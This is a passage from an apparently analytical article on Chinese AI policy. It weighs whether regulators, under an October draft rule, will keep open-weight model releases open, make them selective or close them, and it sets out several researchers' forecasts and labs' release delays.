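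Yet only days earlier, Reuters had reported on the commerce ministry's meetings about restricting access to the best models. Graylin suggests that the lab leaders may not have known about the plans, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed weights. The October draft best supports the third explanation. Zhipu's leaders probably knew about the plans, since the company reportedly attended the meetings, but Graylin does not name the labs whose leaders spoke to him.

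The statements are compatible with the meetings, since the ministry may have asked companies how certain rules would affect them without telling anyone to stop publishing. Lab leaders also had a reason to reassure foreign visitors, because businesses abroad will hesitate to build on a model whose next version may never be released. Their comments are fair evidence that, as of July, officials had not ordered companies to close their models, but weak evidence of how officials might treat a stronger model.

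### Open, selective or closed

Kristy Loke, a researcher who also contributed to the Asia Society report, expects China to remain open. Loke bases this forecast on how regulators have behaved since 2023. They controlled content and tested models before launch, but DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot still published their models. Loke sees little reason for a blanket ban if officials can combine testing and monitoring with narrow prohibitions. But Loke calls the question of whether openness means open weights "almost beside the point". By that standard, China could stay open by sharing expertise and infrastructure while keeping its best models at home.

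Cheung and Wang's forecast of tiered governance is more specific, and the October draft largely matches it. The spokesperson described the draft as an example of tiered and classified management. Schaefer expected another form of selective openness, in which anyone could use a new model online immediately but the weights would be released only after a security review. Developers already leave short gaps between announcing a model and releasing its weights. Moonshot uploaded K3's weights 11 days after unveiling the model, and Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's for about two weeks while partners tested it. A regulator could lengthen these gaps without a formal ban.

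Forecasts that China will stop releasing open models depend on conditions it has not clearly met. In an article by Shen (2026), Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego says officials may find open models too dangerous once the models approach the hacking and biological abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic initially limited to selected American organisations. Alex He expects openness to last for now but thinks China will protect its weights and talent more closely if it nears the technological lead. Either condition could be met without the other, because a model could be dangerous while still behind the best American ones, or ahead of them and harmless.

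The draft contains signs of both concerns. The ban on exporting malicious-code technology supports Witzke's reasoning, while the top-ten threshold suggests that officials also want to protect China's position in the field. Officials have not yet stopped a leading open release over either concern. Chinese models still trail the best American ones at hacking and on most broad tests.

Selective openness currently has the best support. In the 2026 Straits Times commentary *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is allowing open releases to continue while making clear that it can stop them. Developers in other countries have reason to take that possibility seriously, because under the draft, officials could restrict future releases without a new law by withdrawing the automatic licence or moving a technology to the prohibited class. They could not restrict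 weights that people have already downloaded.

Such restrictions may also become less harmful to most businesses. Schaefer suggests that within a year or two most businesses could have a model good enough for routine work, such as processing documents, and keep it for several years. A six-month wait for new weights would then matter much less to them than it would today, though it would still matter to developers such as Moonshot, whose higher prices depend on being ahead.
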